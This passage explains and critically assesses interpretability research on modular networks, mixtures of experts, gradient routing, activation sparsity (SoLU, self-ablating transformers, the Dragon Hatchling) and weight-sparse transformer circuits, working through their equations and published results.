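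The researchers see this as a sign of specialisation, but their appendix suggests redundancy. According to the appendix, the chart counts the clusters that fail when used alone. For many samples in the modular model, only one cluster failed, so any of the other three was enough. If the clusters were specialised, one would succeed and three would fail. The attention heads and the residual stream may also have been enough for some of these predictions without any cluster, which the researchers could check by switching off all four at once.

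The GPT-2 clusters were also less separate than those in a simple layered network. The loss limited which part of the residual stream each cluster could take input from, but in this run it did not limit where each cluster could add its output, so later layers could mix the clusters' outputs.

There are other ways to make modules, and they differ most in who decides what each module is for.

| Method | What separates the modules | Who assigns the roles |
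|---|---|---|
| Clusterability loss | Pressure against weights between clusters | Training |
| Mixture of experts | A router sends each token to a few experts | Training |
| Gradient routing | Each example updates only certain parts | The designer |
| Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners | A router sends each token to one expert | The designers at first, then training |

### Experts chosen by a router

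Many of the largest language models already contain modules, mainly because this saves computation. In a mixture of experts, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and activates only the best few. The output is

$$y = \sum_i g_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is expert $i$'s output and $g_i$ is its routing weight, which is zero for every expert the router leaves out. Nobody tells the experts what to specialise in. The router and the experts learn together, from the same prediction loss.

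A router could reduce superposition by sending unrelated inputs to different experts. Chaudhari and colleagues found in toy models that superposition decreased as the share of active experts fell. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested the idea on 12 language models. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a feature of computer code, from the activations of only a few units. A single unit in an expert was often nearly enough to detect a concept, whereas classifiers for dense models usually needed many units. OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6% of its experts, had cleaner units than Mixtral, which activates 25%.

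The comparison probably favours the experts, however. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it, and reported the best expert's score for each concept. A unit that responds to both poetry and dice looks monosemantic if its expert never receives text about dice. This filtering helps a reader who also knows what the router does, but it can also inflate the score. If 95% of the tokens reaching an expert are examples of the concept, a classifier that labels every token as an example scores 0.97 out of 1 on their measure.

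Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe hundreds of whole experts, based on the 20 texts in which each expert's output was largest. A second model used the descriptions to recognise other texts that activated each expert, usually scoring above 0.8. The experts seemed to perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), completing chemical suffixes or continuing lists of Iranian provinces and counties. For 30 experts, a language model then wrote new prompts from the descriptions alone, and the researchers checked the prompts by hand. The expert was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word, and about 80% of the time, the router did not select it on prompts written for other experts. The descriptions therefore have some predictive value, but they may be incomplete, because an expert's largest outputs, like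 a single unit's strongest activations, may not be typical.

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue nearly the opposite, that single experts stay polysemantic and the unit to interpret is the path a token takes through the experts of successive layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, they grouped tokens that had the same top-ranked expert in each of nine middle layers. One group contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

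The number of possible paths explains part of this. One choice among 32 experts can divide tokens into only 32 groups, so each group has to be broad. Nine such choices allow 32<sup>9</sup>, or about 35 trillion, paths. Tokens that take the same path are likely to have a lot in common, whatever the experts do. Ye and colleagues tested this partly by clustering the model's hidden activity instead of its routes, and at least 95% of those clusters were interpretable too. However, the part of the activity that the router uses grouped tokens more by function than by spelling. Ten tokens from one of its clusters included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the part the router doesn't use. A list of paths classifies tokens more finely, but it doesn't explain what any expert computes.

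The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they examine different sets of inputs. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert by the inputs on which it has the most effect, while Ye and colleagues consider every token for which it is the router's first choice. An expert could have a recognisable speciality and still do many other things on other inputs. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic, and they advise treating the labels as tentative. Park and colleagues designed Monet (2025) to have monosemantic experts from the start, but Golechha and colleagues note that even in Monet, training determines which inputs each expert receives.

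### Choosing the roles in advance

A designer who wants a module for a particular purpose can control which data train it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing only the learning step. In ordinary training, every example produces an error signal (the gradient) that can adjust every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the signal by a mask that depends on the example. For a layer with activations $h$ and mask $m$, it replaces $h$ with

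$$m\odot h + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{stop}(h)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\mathrm{stop}$ keeps a value unchanged but blocks the error signal. The two terms add up to $h$, so the network's output is the same as before. Only the units with $m = 1$ pass on what the example teaches.

As a first test, the researchers trained a network to compress images of digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild the images. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the last 16, and added an L1 penalty on all 32. They then trained a separate decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild the digits 5–9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. A network trained on only one set of digits could rebuild the other set too, so the data alone did not explain the separation.

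Modules in language models also learned material related to what designers had assigned them. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream, and that entry also came to represent words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption, and suggest that once a region has learned something useful, it also helps with related examples not routed there. The error on those examples would then fall, so training would push the rest of the network less to learn the same thing.

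Absorption helps remove an ability when the labels are incomplete. The researchers trained small models on children's stories and tried to remove the ability to predict stories about forests and trees. They routed labelled stories to extra units and later deleted those units. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method removed more of the ability than retraining a model without the labelled stories, because the retrained model could still learn from the unlabelled ones. The routing method also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data they routed.

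In a larger test, a module performed its assigned role only imperfectly. Cloud and colleagues took a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP units in each of eight layers. They deleted those units, trained the model briefly on general text to repair it, and then retrained it on two virology examples to see how easily it regained the knowledge.

| Text | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise in loss after repair and retraining |
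|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Virology, ignoring the 20 routed words | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| General web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Cloud and colleagues emphasise the last column. The lasting damage was mostly to virology and extended beyond the 20 words, but it was modest. A rise of 0.18 means the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability, on a geometric average. The deletion at first hurt general text even more than virology text, so the rest of the model must have relied on those units for much else. The designer can therefore choose where the model learns virology, but cannot stop it from learning other things there.

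### Experts modelled on brain networks

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) copied each layer of an existing language model four times, including its attention heads, and added a router that sends each token to one copy. They chose the four modules, which they call experts, to match brain networks. The language expert corresponds to the network for language, the logic expert to the one for demanding reasoning, the social expert to the one for thinking about other people's minds, and the world expert to the one for memory and world knowledge.

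The researchers collected 3,055 worked answers to questions about subjects such as mathematics, social situations and biology. GPT-4o set the four experts' initial roles by assigning each sentence in these answers to one of them. In the first stage of training, each expert learned from the sentences assigned to it. In the second, the router learned to choose among the experts. In the third, the whole model trained on 939,000 ordinary examples without role labels.

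The experts mostly kept their roles through the third stage. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered mathematics scores, whereas removing the social expert slightly raised them. The router was also more likely to select the social expert for sentences that people had rated as being about mental states (a correlation of about 0.7). The language expert remained less specialised. Removing it lowered scores on most tasks, which is understandable because every task involved text.

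The resemblance to the brain was weaker when the researchers tested for it using a method from neuroscience. They ran "localiser" tests, which find brain regions by comparing responses to two kinds of stimulus, and checked which expert contained the most selective units. The test for demanding reasoning pointed to the logic expert. The language test pointed to the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The test for understanding other minds did not clearly isolate the social expert, though it used only ten pairs of stimuli and may have been too weak. Still, an expert's name reflects the labels used in training and does not prove that the expert works like the corresponding brain network.

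There is some evidence of more human-like behaviour. On ten measures from psychology experiments, such as how people explore and take risks, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with these experts was closer to human results than two controls trained on the same data, one with the same architecture but no assigned roles and the other an ordinary dense model. The advantage was less clear for the three-billion-parameter version, which also scored below the dense model on seven of eight ability benchmarks, though usually by a small margin. It solved 57.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 58.0% for the dense model and 51.6% for the model without assigned roles.

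Scaling this up may be difficult, because the method worked less reliably when only the MLPs were copied and the experts shared attention heads, which is the more common design. With that design, the experts took on their roles in the one-billion-parameter Llama, but not in the three-billion-parameter Llama or in a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not tested any model larger than three billion parameters.

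### What remains unreadable

A well-separated module can still be unreadable inside. Each cluster in a layer of GPT-2 small has 768 MLP units, and the clusterability loss does not reward making any of them monosemantic. For example, suppose two units in a cluster each have one incoming weight of 1. Replacing those weights with the blends (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) keeps the sum of the squares at 2, so $C$ does not change. An L1 penalty would discourage the blends.

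Golechha and colleagues argue that modules also reduce the number of features that a layer can represent. The number of nearly independent directions that fit in a layer with $n$ units grows roughly as $e^{cn}$, for some constant $c$, while $k$ separate modules have room for about $k\,e^{cn/k}$. These are limits on capacity and don't measure how many features the network has learned. The smaller number still grows exponentially with the size of a module, which leaves plenty of room for superposition. Tighter limits might also force more features to share units, a concern Nainani raised about sparse wiring.

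A module's boundary may also not match any human concept. The CIFAR-10 cluster for ships, airplanes and birds might detect pointed fronts, or it might equally detect open backgrounds, since all three often appear against sky or water. Knowing which categories depend on the cluster doesn't show which feature it detects. To find out, someone would have to vary the fronts and the backgrounds separately.

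Cloud and colleagues answer part of this objection by giving modules a more limited purpose. They argue that a designer who can control a few safety-critical abilities doesn't need to fully understand the network. A person can delete or monitor a module without knowing how it works inside. But this makes the boundaries between modules more important, and some abilities can't be cleanly separated from others. They acknowledge that much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons is ordinary biology, so removing the ability to make them may unavoidably damage the network's general knowledge of biology.

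## Limiting how many units are active at once

Dividing a network into modules leaves open what the units inside each one respond to. A limit on how many units can be active at once is aimed at the units themselves, and the idea comes from research on vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the first visual area of the cortex describes each image with as few active cells as possible, which they called sparse coding. They modelled a small patch of a photograph, $I$, as a sum of learned patterns $\phi_i$, each multiplied by an activity $a_i$, and minimised

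$$\sum_p \Big(I_p-\sum_i a_i\phi_{i,p}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

where $p$ runs over the pixels and $S$ is a charge that grows with activity, such as $|a_i|$. After training on natural scenes, most of the patterns were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the stimuli that cells in this area prefer. Edges appear because they are common in natural scenes and make whole rows of pixels change together. For example, suppose a patch contains a line of eight pixels, each with a value of 1. With one pattern per pixel, describing the line takes eight active units and a total activity of 8. A single line-shaped pattern, scaled so that its squared pixel values also add up to 1, can do it with one unit and an activity of about 2.8.

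### Three ways to limit activity

Sparse coding searches for the best set of activities for each image, whereas a layer of a language model has to compute its activations in one step. Researchers therefore build the limit on active units into that step. The table shows how three common rules affect four units whose inputs are 4, 3, 1 and −2.

| Rule | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4, 3, 1, 0 | Removes negative values, one unit at a time |
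| Keep the $k$ strongest (here $k=2$) | 4, 3, 0, 0 | Fixes the number of active units |
| Multiply by a softmax | 2.8, 0.8, 0.04, 0.00 | Strong units suppress weak ones without quite silencing them |

None of these rules directly rewards a unit for having a single meaning. A unit that fires only for texts about poetry (2% of texts) and dice (1%) is silent on at least 97% of texts but still polysemantic. The theorems on energy and non-negative firing do favour one variable per neuron, but only under strict assumptions. The hope is that a limit on activity works indirectly, because superposition often spreads one feature over many units, and the limit discourages this.

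### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested the softmax rule in transformers with up to about 50 billion parameters. They replaced the activation function in every MLP with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

For example, in a layer of eight units, one feature might give a single unit an input of 4, while another gives four units an input of 2 each. Both features have a strength of 4, measured as the square root of the summed squares of their inputs.

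| | Strength of input | After SoLU | After SoLU and normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on one unit | 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Feature spread over four units | 4 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

SoLU leaves the concentrated feature four times as strong as the spread one, so training favors giving important features their own units. But models with SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models.

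Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU, which subtracts the layer's average and divides by its standard deviation. At every size, the resulting models performed like ordinary models within 5% of their own size. As the last column shows, however, normalisation also restores the spread feature to full strength. The softmax divides every unit by the same total, and normalisation cancels any such common factor:

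$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

The division that makes the units compete therefore changes the activations that people inspect, which come before normalisation, but not what the model computes. The remaining function is $x\,e^x$, which exaggerates differences, so an input of 4 produces about 15 times as much output as an input of 2. A strong feature on a single unit will still drown out a feature spread across several units, but the spread feature gets through when no such strong feature is present.

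Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models have two tiers of features for this reason. They looked for the hidden tier in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples of text that activated the neuron. Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalisation than before. The check was informal, covered only one neuron and was not blinded, but its result is consistent with the algebra.

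The main experiment measured how many neurons people could interpret quickly. Some of the researchers looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with between one and 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. They checked only 60 neurons per model, so the gap in the largest model is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance. They also trained a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU. Its score was about halfway between those of the SoLU and ordinary models, so SoLU may account for only part of the gain.

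The test also favours SoLU, because SoLU suppresses weak activations and the researchers looked only at passages with strong activations. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they no longer consider this measure a good guide for designing monosemantic models.

The readable neurons were still useful. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress on the first MLP layers of ordinary models, but in SoLU models they quickly found early neurons that put split words back together or identified the language of a word. Three of them responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. A neuron in the middle layers responded to numbers only when they counted people. Late neurons turned words back into tokens, and one fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely, as in "stragglers". In a one-layer model, the researchers could also check a neuron's meaning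 against its effect on the output. For example, a neuron that fired on base64 (a way of writing data as seemingly random letters and digits) made further base64 text more likely and common English words less likely.

Elhage and colleagues regard the drop in performance without normalisation as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models got worse when spreading features across units became difficult and recovered when it became possible again. If they are right, a limit on activity that actually prevents superposition will make a language model noticeably worse.

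### Masks that operate only during training

Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, used the second rule, keeping only the $k$ strongest units. They added gates that gave each MLP unit and attention unit a score $s_i$ for the current input, and a mask that set all but the $k$ highest-scoring units to zero. They ran the network with and without the mask in parallel and trained it to minimise the sum of the two prediction losses. After training, they discarded the gates, which left a standard transformer with no limit on its activity.

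An all-or-nothing mask is difficult to train, because a small change in a score usually has no effect on which units the mask removes. When calculating how to adjust the weights, Ferrao and colleagues therefore replaced the mask with the smooth weights

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},\qquad T=s_{(k)}-s_{(k+1)}$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score. (Their formula also subtracts a threshold from every score, but it cancels out.) The closer the last unit kept is to the first one removed, the more sharply the weights separate them.

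The models had 3.6 million parameters and were trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. To measure circuits, the researchers used sentences such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the park. Ben gave a ball to", where the next word should be "Anna". They used an automatic search to remove connections that had little effect on the model's predictions, then counted the rest. The table shows results for the version in which each layer chooses its own mask.

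| Model | Connections in circuit | Active autoencoder features | Perplexity | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 | 7.2 | 5.73 | 0.44 |
| $k=8$ | 36 | 5.0 | 6.47 | 0.67 |
| $k=4$ | 30 | 4.0 | 6.58 | 0.76 |
| $k=2$ | 54 | 4.9 | 6.55 | 0.71 |
| $k=1$ | 36 | 5.3 | 6.58 | 0.70 |

All the circuits were smaller than the ordinary model's, but tightening the limit did not consistently shrink them further. In a second version, a first pass through the whole network set all the masks together, and the circuits had between 30 and 70 connections. Sparse autoencoders needed fewer active features to describe the activity of the self-ablating models, and the autoencoders' reconstructions preserved the models' behaviour slightly better. The interpretability of single neurons improved less. In the one self-ablating model tested, GPT-4o mini's explanations predicted activations slightly better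 than in the ordinary model, with an average score of 0.46 compared with 0.41.

Perplexity, the exponential of the pretraining loss, rose by 13–22% across both versions, so the models gave the correct next token about 11–18% less probability, on a geometric average. This is a larger drop than the abstract's phrase "without compromising language modelling performance" implies. The search also used the same removal threshold for every model and did not require the circuits to perform the task equally well. A model that had learned the task less well could therefore have had a smaller circuit.

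The paper's subtitle is "More Interpretability, Less Sparsity" because the L1 norm rose in every self-ablating model. That rise is weak evidence that sparsity fell. The paper describes the norm as a measure of activations in one place and of weights in another, but either way it measures total size, not the number of zeros. Doubling every weight would double the norm without adding any connections. The researchers also turned off weight decay, so training did not penalize large weights.

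The experiment counts against a simple link between sparsity and interpretability, because the finished models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model even though nothing limits their activity. The limit during training may have changed how computation was divided among the units, in a way that lasted after the limit was removed. Confirming this would require tests on larger models and a comparison with a dense model of the same perplexity.

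### The Dragon Hatchling

The Dragon Hatchling (BDH) is a language model in which activity is never negative and usually sparse. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues at the company Pathway designed it to link transformers and models of the brain (*The Dragon Hatchling*, 2025). It has far more neurons than a transformer of the same size. A version with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons, which communicate by compressing their activity into 256 numbers and expanding it again.

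For every token, each layer produces two lists with one entry per neuron. The list $x$ gathers what the layers so far have suggested, and $y$ is what remains after the model consults its memory of the text. The memory is a table $\sigma$ with an entry for every pair of neurons. Leaving out normalisation, and marking new values with a prime, the steps are

$$x'=x+\mathrm{ReLU}(D_xE\,y)$$
$$y'=\mathrm{ReLU}(D_yE\,\sigma x')\odot x'$$
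$$\sigma'=u\,(\sigma+y\,x'^{\mathsf T})$$

where $E$ compresses, $D_x$ and $D_y$ expand, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $u$ makes old memories fade. (The trained models also rotate the memories to keep track of position.) The second step works like an "and": a neuron is active in $y'$ only if it is active in $x'$ and the memory supports it. In the third step, the entry for neurons $i$ and $j$ grows when $i$ is active in one layer and $j$ in the next. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian learning, and Kosowski and colleagues call the entries synapses. Unlike ordinary weights, these change while the model reads.

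About 5% of the entries in $y$ are nonzero at a time, even though training includes no penalty on activity. The share also depends on how predictable the text is. When a small model first processed a random eight-letter word, 4–7.5% of the neurons in one layer were active, and this fell to about 2.5% when the word was repeated. Sparse activity should make the synapses easier to interpret, because a synapse can grow only when both of its neurons fire, so most synapses do not grow during most of a text.

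Kosowski and colleagues trained models with 10 million to one billion parameters and report losses that rival those of transformers built like GPT-2. In the translation comparison, an extended version that Pathway uses internally matched the transformer at every size, but the basic design described above did not.

The claim about concepts is based on a model trained to translate European Parliament proceedings. The researchers searched its synapses for ones that distinguished sentences about a concept from other sentences, and found one for currencies and another for countries. The currency synapse's value rose after both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", so it doesn't depend on one word. To test this synapse, the researchers had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currencies. If each currency sentence is paired with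 each politics sentence, the synapse's value was higher for the currency sentence in about 95% of the 2,500 pairs.

This is good evidence that the synapse can detect currencies, since the test sentences were new, but much weaker evidence that it responds to nothing else. A synapse that responds to prices, banks or trade might have passed the same test. Testing the synapse on sentences about those subjects that name no currency would help to rule this out. The test also doesn't show whether the model uses the synapse to translate, or that such synapses are typical. A group of 8,192 neurons, the size that Kosowski and colleagues studied in another model, has 67 million pairs, and a search that large may well find a few good detectors in any network.

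The synapses people inspect also differ from the memory the model uses. Storing the full table of synapses would take too much space, so the trained models keep only a compressed version with 256 numbers per neuron. In a model with 32,768 neurons, the full table would be 128 times as large. Because of this compression, many synapses share the same stored numbers, much as features share units in superposition, and the model cannot read one synapse in complete isolation. The researchers reconstruct individual synapses for inspection.

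Later work has not settled these questions. Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) describes the result as "proof of interpretability" but relies on the same currency synapse. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) reports that an outside researcher trained a 25-million-parameter version on Polish text, and cautions that the synapses still need causal tests. The same developer's *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines* found lower losses for BDH than for four other designs at 25 to 100 million parameters. But the BDH models did not improve with size, so these short training runs can't confirm how the design scales. The comparison also did not examine synapses.

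Independent tests of the synapses would be more valuable now that Pathway has moved on to models that show less of their reasoning. *BDH-CQ* (2026) introduces a 150-million-parameter successor that solves visual puzzles through repeated internal computation, without writing out the intermediate steps in words. Following its reasoning would require reading its internal activity.

### Readable units and dense connections

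Even if a limit on activity gave every unit one clear meaning, a person would still have to understand the connections between units. Suppose a layer of 10,000 units feeds into a second layer, and 5% of the first layer is active on each token. To explain why a unit in the second layer fired on one token, a person has to consider 500 contributions instead of 10,000. But a different 500 units may be active on the next token, so a general account of when the unit fires still involves all 10,000 weights.

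The Dragon Hatchling has this problem too, because any neuron can influence any other through the 256 shared numbers. Kosowski and colleagues calculated the resulting connections within one group of 8,192 neurons and discarded those too weak to distinguish from noise. The remaining 46,820, about six per neuron, formed clusters more than random connections would. They might be simple enough to study, but the model still uses the discarded connections, and their combined effect could matter.

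In another experiment, they trained one copy of a translation model further on English and French and another on English and Portuguese, then merged the two by putting their neurons side by side and averaging the other parameters. Without more training, the merged model translated into English almost as well as the specialised models, with a loss for French of 0.40 instead of 0.36. But when translating from English, it mixed French, Portuguese and Spanish, and its loss for French was 0.77, up from the specialised model's 0.31. The neurons for each language evidently still worked, but the merged model could not keep them apart when choosing words.

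Elhage and colleagues similarly argue that even a reliable label for every one of GPT-3's millions of neurons would not be enough to understand the whole model. To reduce the number of connections a person has to follow, researchers have to constrain the weights as well as the activity.

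## Setting most of a transformer's weights to zero

The simplest way to limit connections is to allow only a few of them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in November 2025, in work that later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. In their sparsest transformers, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They wanted to undo superposition, not imitate the brain, so their models resemble it only in having few connections.

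Limiting the number of nonzero weights discourages a network from spreading a concept across several channels (individual entries in the residual stream). Suppose ten neurons use the same concept. They need ten weights to read it if it occupies one channel, and 40 if it is spread over four. Ordinary training doesn't penalise the extra 30 weights, but under a fixed limit they leave fewer for everything else.

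Limiting the number of nonzero weights doesn't directly stop two unrelated concepts from sharing a channel, which was Nainani's worry about sparse wiring. Gao and colleagues respond by making their models wide. They can add channels and neurons without adding connections because the limit counts only nonzero weights.

### From dense to sparse during training

The models resemble GPT-2, usually with eight layers and 2,048 channels. Their training data was Python code written by two versions of GPT-4. It consisted of 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of more typical code. Each training step has two parts:

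1. An optimiser called AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, updates all the weights, including those at zero.
2. The program ranks the weights in each matrix by absolute size, keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

For example, if a row of five weights is 0.9, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.05 and the limit is two nonzero weights, the row becomes 0.9, −0.5, 0, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero can come back only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight that was kept, so the early choice of which weights to keep could be hard to reverse. Gao and colleagues started with a dense network and tightened the limit steadily over the first half of training, which helped substantially. They still think their method explores the possible sets of connections inefficiently.

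The limit on nonzero weights applies to almost all the model's parameters, including the biases and the table that converts tokens into activations. The main exception is a dense table that predicts the next token from the current one alone. This table is easy to interpret, and with it the sparse weights don't need to encode which tokens often follow each other. The program also leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights so that fewer neurons become permanently inactive.

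The model also limits activations, though less strictly than weights. At most points in each layer, it keeps the quarter of activations furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. A moderate limit on activations made circuits smaller for a given capability, but a strict one worsened the trade-off between circuit size and capability. Weight sparsity also concentrated the residual stream's activity in fewer channels, without any direct limit on that stream.

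### Isolating a circuit

In each of Gao and colleagues' 20 tasks, the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some Python code. The right choice depends on one feature of the code:

| Task | Choice | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | `")` or `')` | The quotation mark that opened it |
| Counting brackets | `]` or `]]` | Whether the list is nested |
| Variable type | `.add` or `+=` | Whether the variable began as a set or a string |
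| Opening a file | `'r'` or `'w'` | Whether the file's name suggests reading or writing |
| Kind of loop | `in` or `:` | Whether the line began with `for` or `while` |

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform the task. A node is a neuron, a query, key or value channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest useful MLP circuit therefore has three nodes (a read, a neuron and a write) and two edges.

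The search gives every node $i$ a learned number $\tau_i$ and replaces its activation $x_i$ with

$$\sigma(\tau_i)\,x_i + \big(1-\sigma(\tau_i)\big)\,\bar x_i$$

where $\sigma$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and $\bar x_i$ is the node's average activation over the training text. A node is therefore either left alone or frozen at its average. The search adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimise the task loss plus a charge for each node kept, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Because $\sigma$ jumps from 0 to 1, the search uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place when it calculates the adjustments. It then fine-tunes the number of nodes so that the task loss is exactly 0.15, which means that the circuit gives the right answer about 86% probability, on a geometric average.

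Freezing nodes at their average over all text is a stricter test than a common alternative, swapping activations between two versions of a prompt. In the variable-type task, both versions use the same variable name, so swapping would leave the name intact everywhere and miss the part of the circuit that copies it. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that swapping made good scores much easier to get but produced unsatisfying circuits.

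They compared a sparse model with a dense one with similar pretraining loss. Across the 20 tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges, and the ratio was similar at other target losses. Freezing the circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Drori (2026) replicated the main results in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* but disputes that the circuits reflect the model's true computations.

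Part of the sixteenfold difference comes from how the measure works. If a circuit keeps 20 channels and 20 neurons that read from them, a dense matrix connects every pair and contributes 400 edges, even if most of the weights are tiny. A sparse matrix might contribute only 20 or 30. The search removes nodes, not individual edges, so it can't discard the negligible weights in the dense circuit. Gao and colleagues agree that removing edges directly would be better. Counting nodes too would have helped show how much of the gain came from using fewer parts and how much from having fewer connections between them.

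### How the model closes a string

The string-closing circuit is small enough to describe completely. Given code such as `print("Circuits`, the model has to remember which kind of quotation mark opened the string. The opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, either `("` or `('`. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. It uses two neurons in the first MLP and head 82 in a later attention layer:

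| From | To | What the connection does |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 207 | Neuron 863 | Detects a double quote |
| Channel 205 | Neuron 2790 | Detects a single quote |
| Neurons 863 and 2790 | Channel 985 | Makes it positive for either kind of quote |
| Neurons 863 and 2790 | Channel 460 | Makes it positive for a double quote and negative for a single one |
| Channel 985 | Key of head 82 | Marks where the quote is |
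| Channel 460 | Value of head 82 | Provides the kind of quote |
| Value of head 82 | Channel 83 | Delivers the answer to the last token |

The third and fourth rows have two edges each, which makes nine edges in total. The nodes are the two MLP reads (205 and 207), the two neurons, the two MLP writes (460 and 985), the two attention reads (also 460 and 985), the head's query, key and value channels, and the final write to channel 83. The query needs no incoming edge because it is practically constant.

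The last step works because of how attention combines information. The head's output at the last token is

$$\sum_j \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q k_i}}\, v_j$$

where $q$ is the last token's query and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$. Suppose that there are 40 tokens and that $qk_j$ is 6 at the opening quote and 0 everywhere else. The quote then receives $e^6/(e^6+39)$, or 91%, of the attention, and the output is close to its value. A positive value in channel 83 makes `")` more likely, and a negative one makes `')` more likely.

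Gao and colleagues also checked parts of this explanation outside the task. Fixing the query at a constant across all training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. Channel 83's output from this layer was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, even in ordinary code. But they chose this node as a good example, and some nodes did not keep a single meaning outside the task.

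The two neurons, the shared query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in all, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that, with so few edges to check, someone could have found the mechanism by following the weights, without a test designed to reveal it.

### Brackets and a predicted mistake

An explanation is more convincing if it predicts something that nobody has yet observed. The bracket-counting circuit predicted two kinds of mistake. In this task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`, and it does so in three steps:

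1. The token `[` activates three residual channels (759, 826 and 1711), and a value channel in head 125 of attention layer 2 adds them up to detect open brackets.
2. The head's query is almost zero, so it pays equal attention to every token. Its output is therefore the average of the bracket detector over all the text so far, and it writes this average to channel 1249 as a measure of nesting depth.
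3. Head 80 in layer 4 uses the depth as its query and turns it into a yes-or-no answer. If the list seems nested, it writes to channel 1079, which makes `]]` more likely.

The third step relies on an attention sink, a learned constant $s$ that competes with the tokens for attention. The share that goes to the tokens is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q k_j}}{e^{s}+\sum_j e^{q k_j}}$$

When $q$ is small, nearly all the attention goes to the sink and the head writes almost nothing. As $q$ increases, nearly all the attention shifts to the tokens. Because $s$ is large, this shift is fairly sharp, so the head acts as a threshold.

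The weakness is in the second step, because the model computes an average and not a count. Here is a simplified example in which the detector is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.07:

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` | `]]` |
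| Nested list with a long row | 2 | 60 | 0.03 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment that contains `[` | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` | `]` |

Both predicted mistakes appeared in the full model as well as in the extracted circuit. When Gao and colleagues put an unmatched bracket in a comment above a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]`. As they lengthened a nested list, the signal in channel 1249 weakened and the model switched to `]`. These results are much better evidence than a plausible diagram of the circuit, because the predictions could easily have failed.

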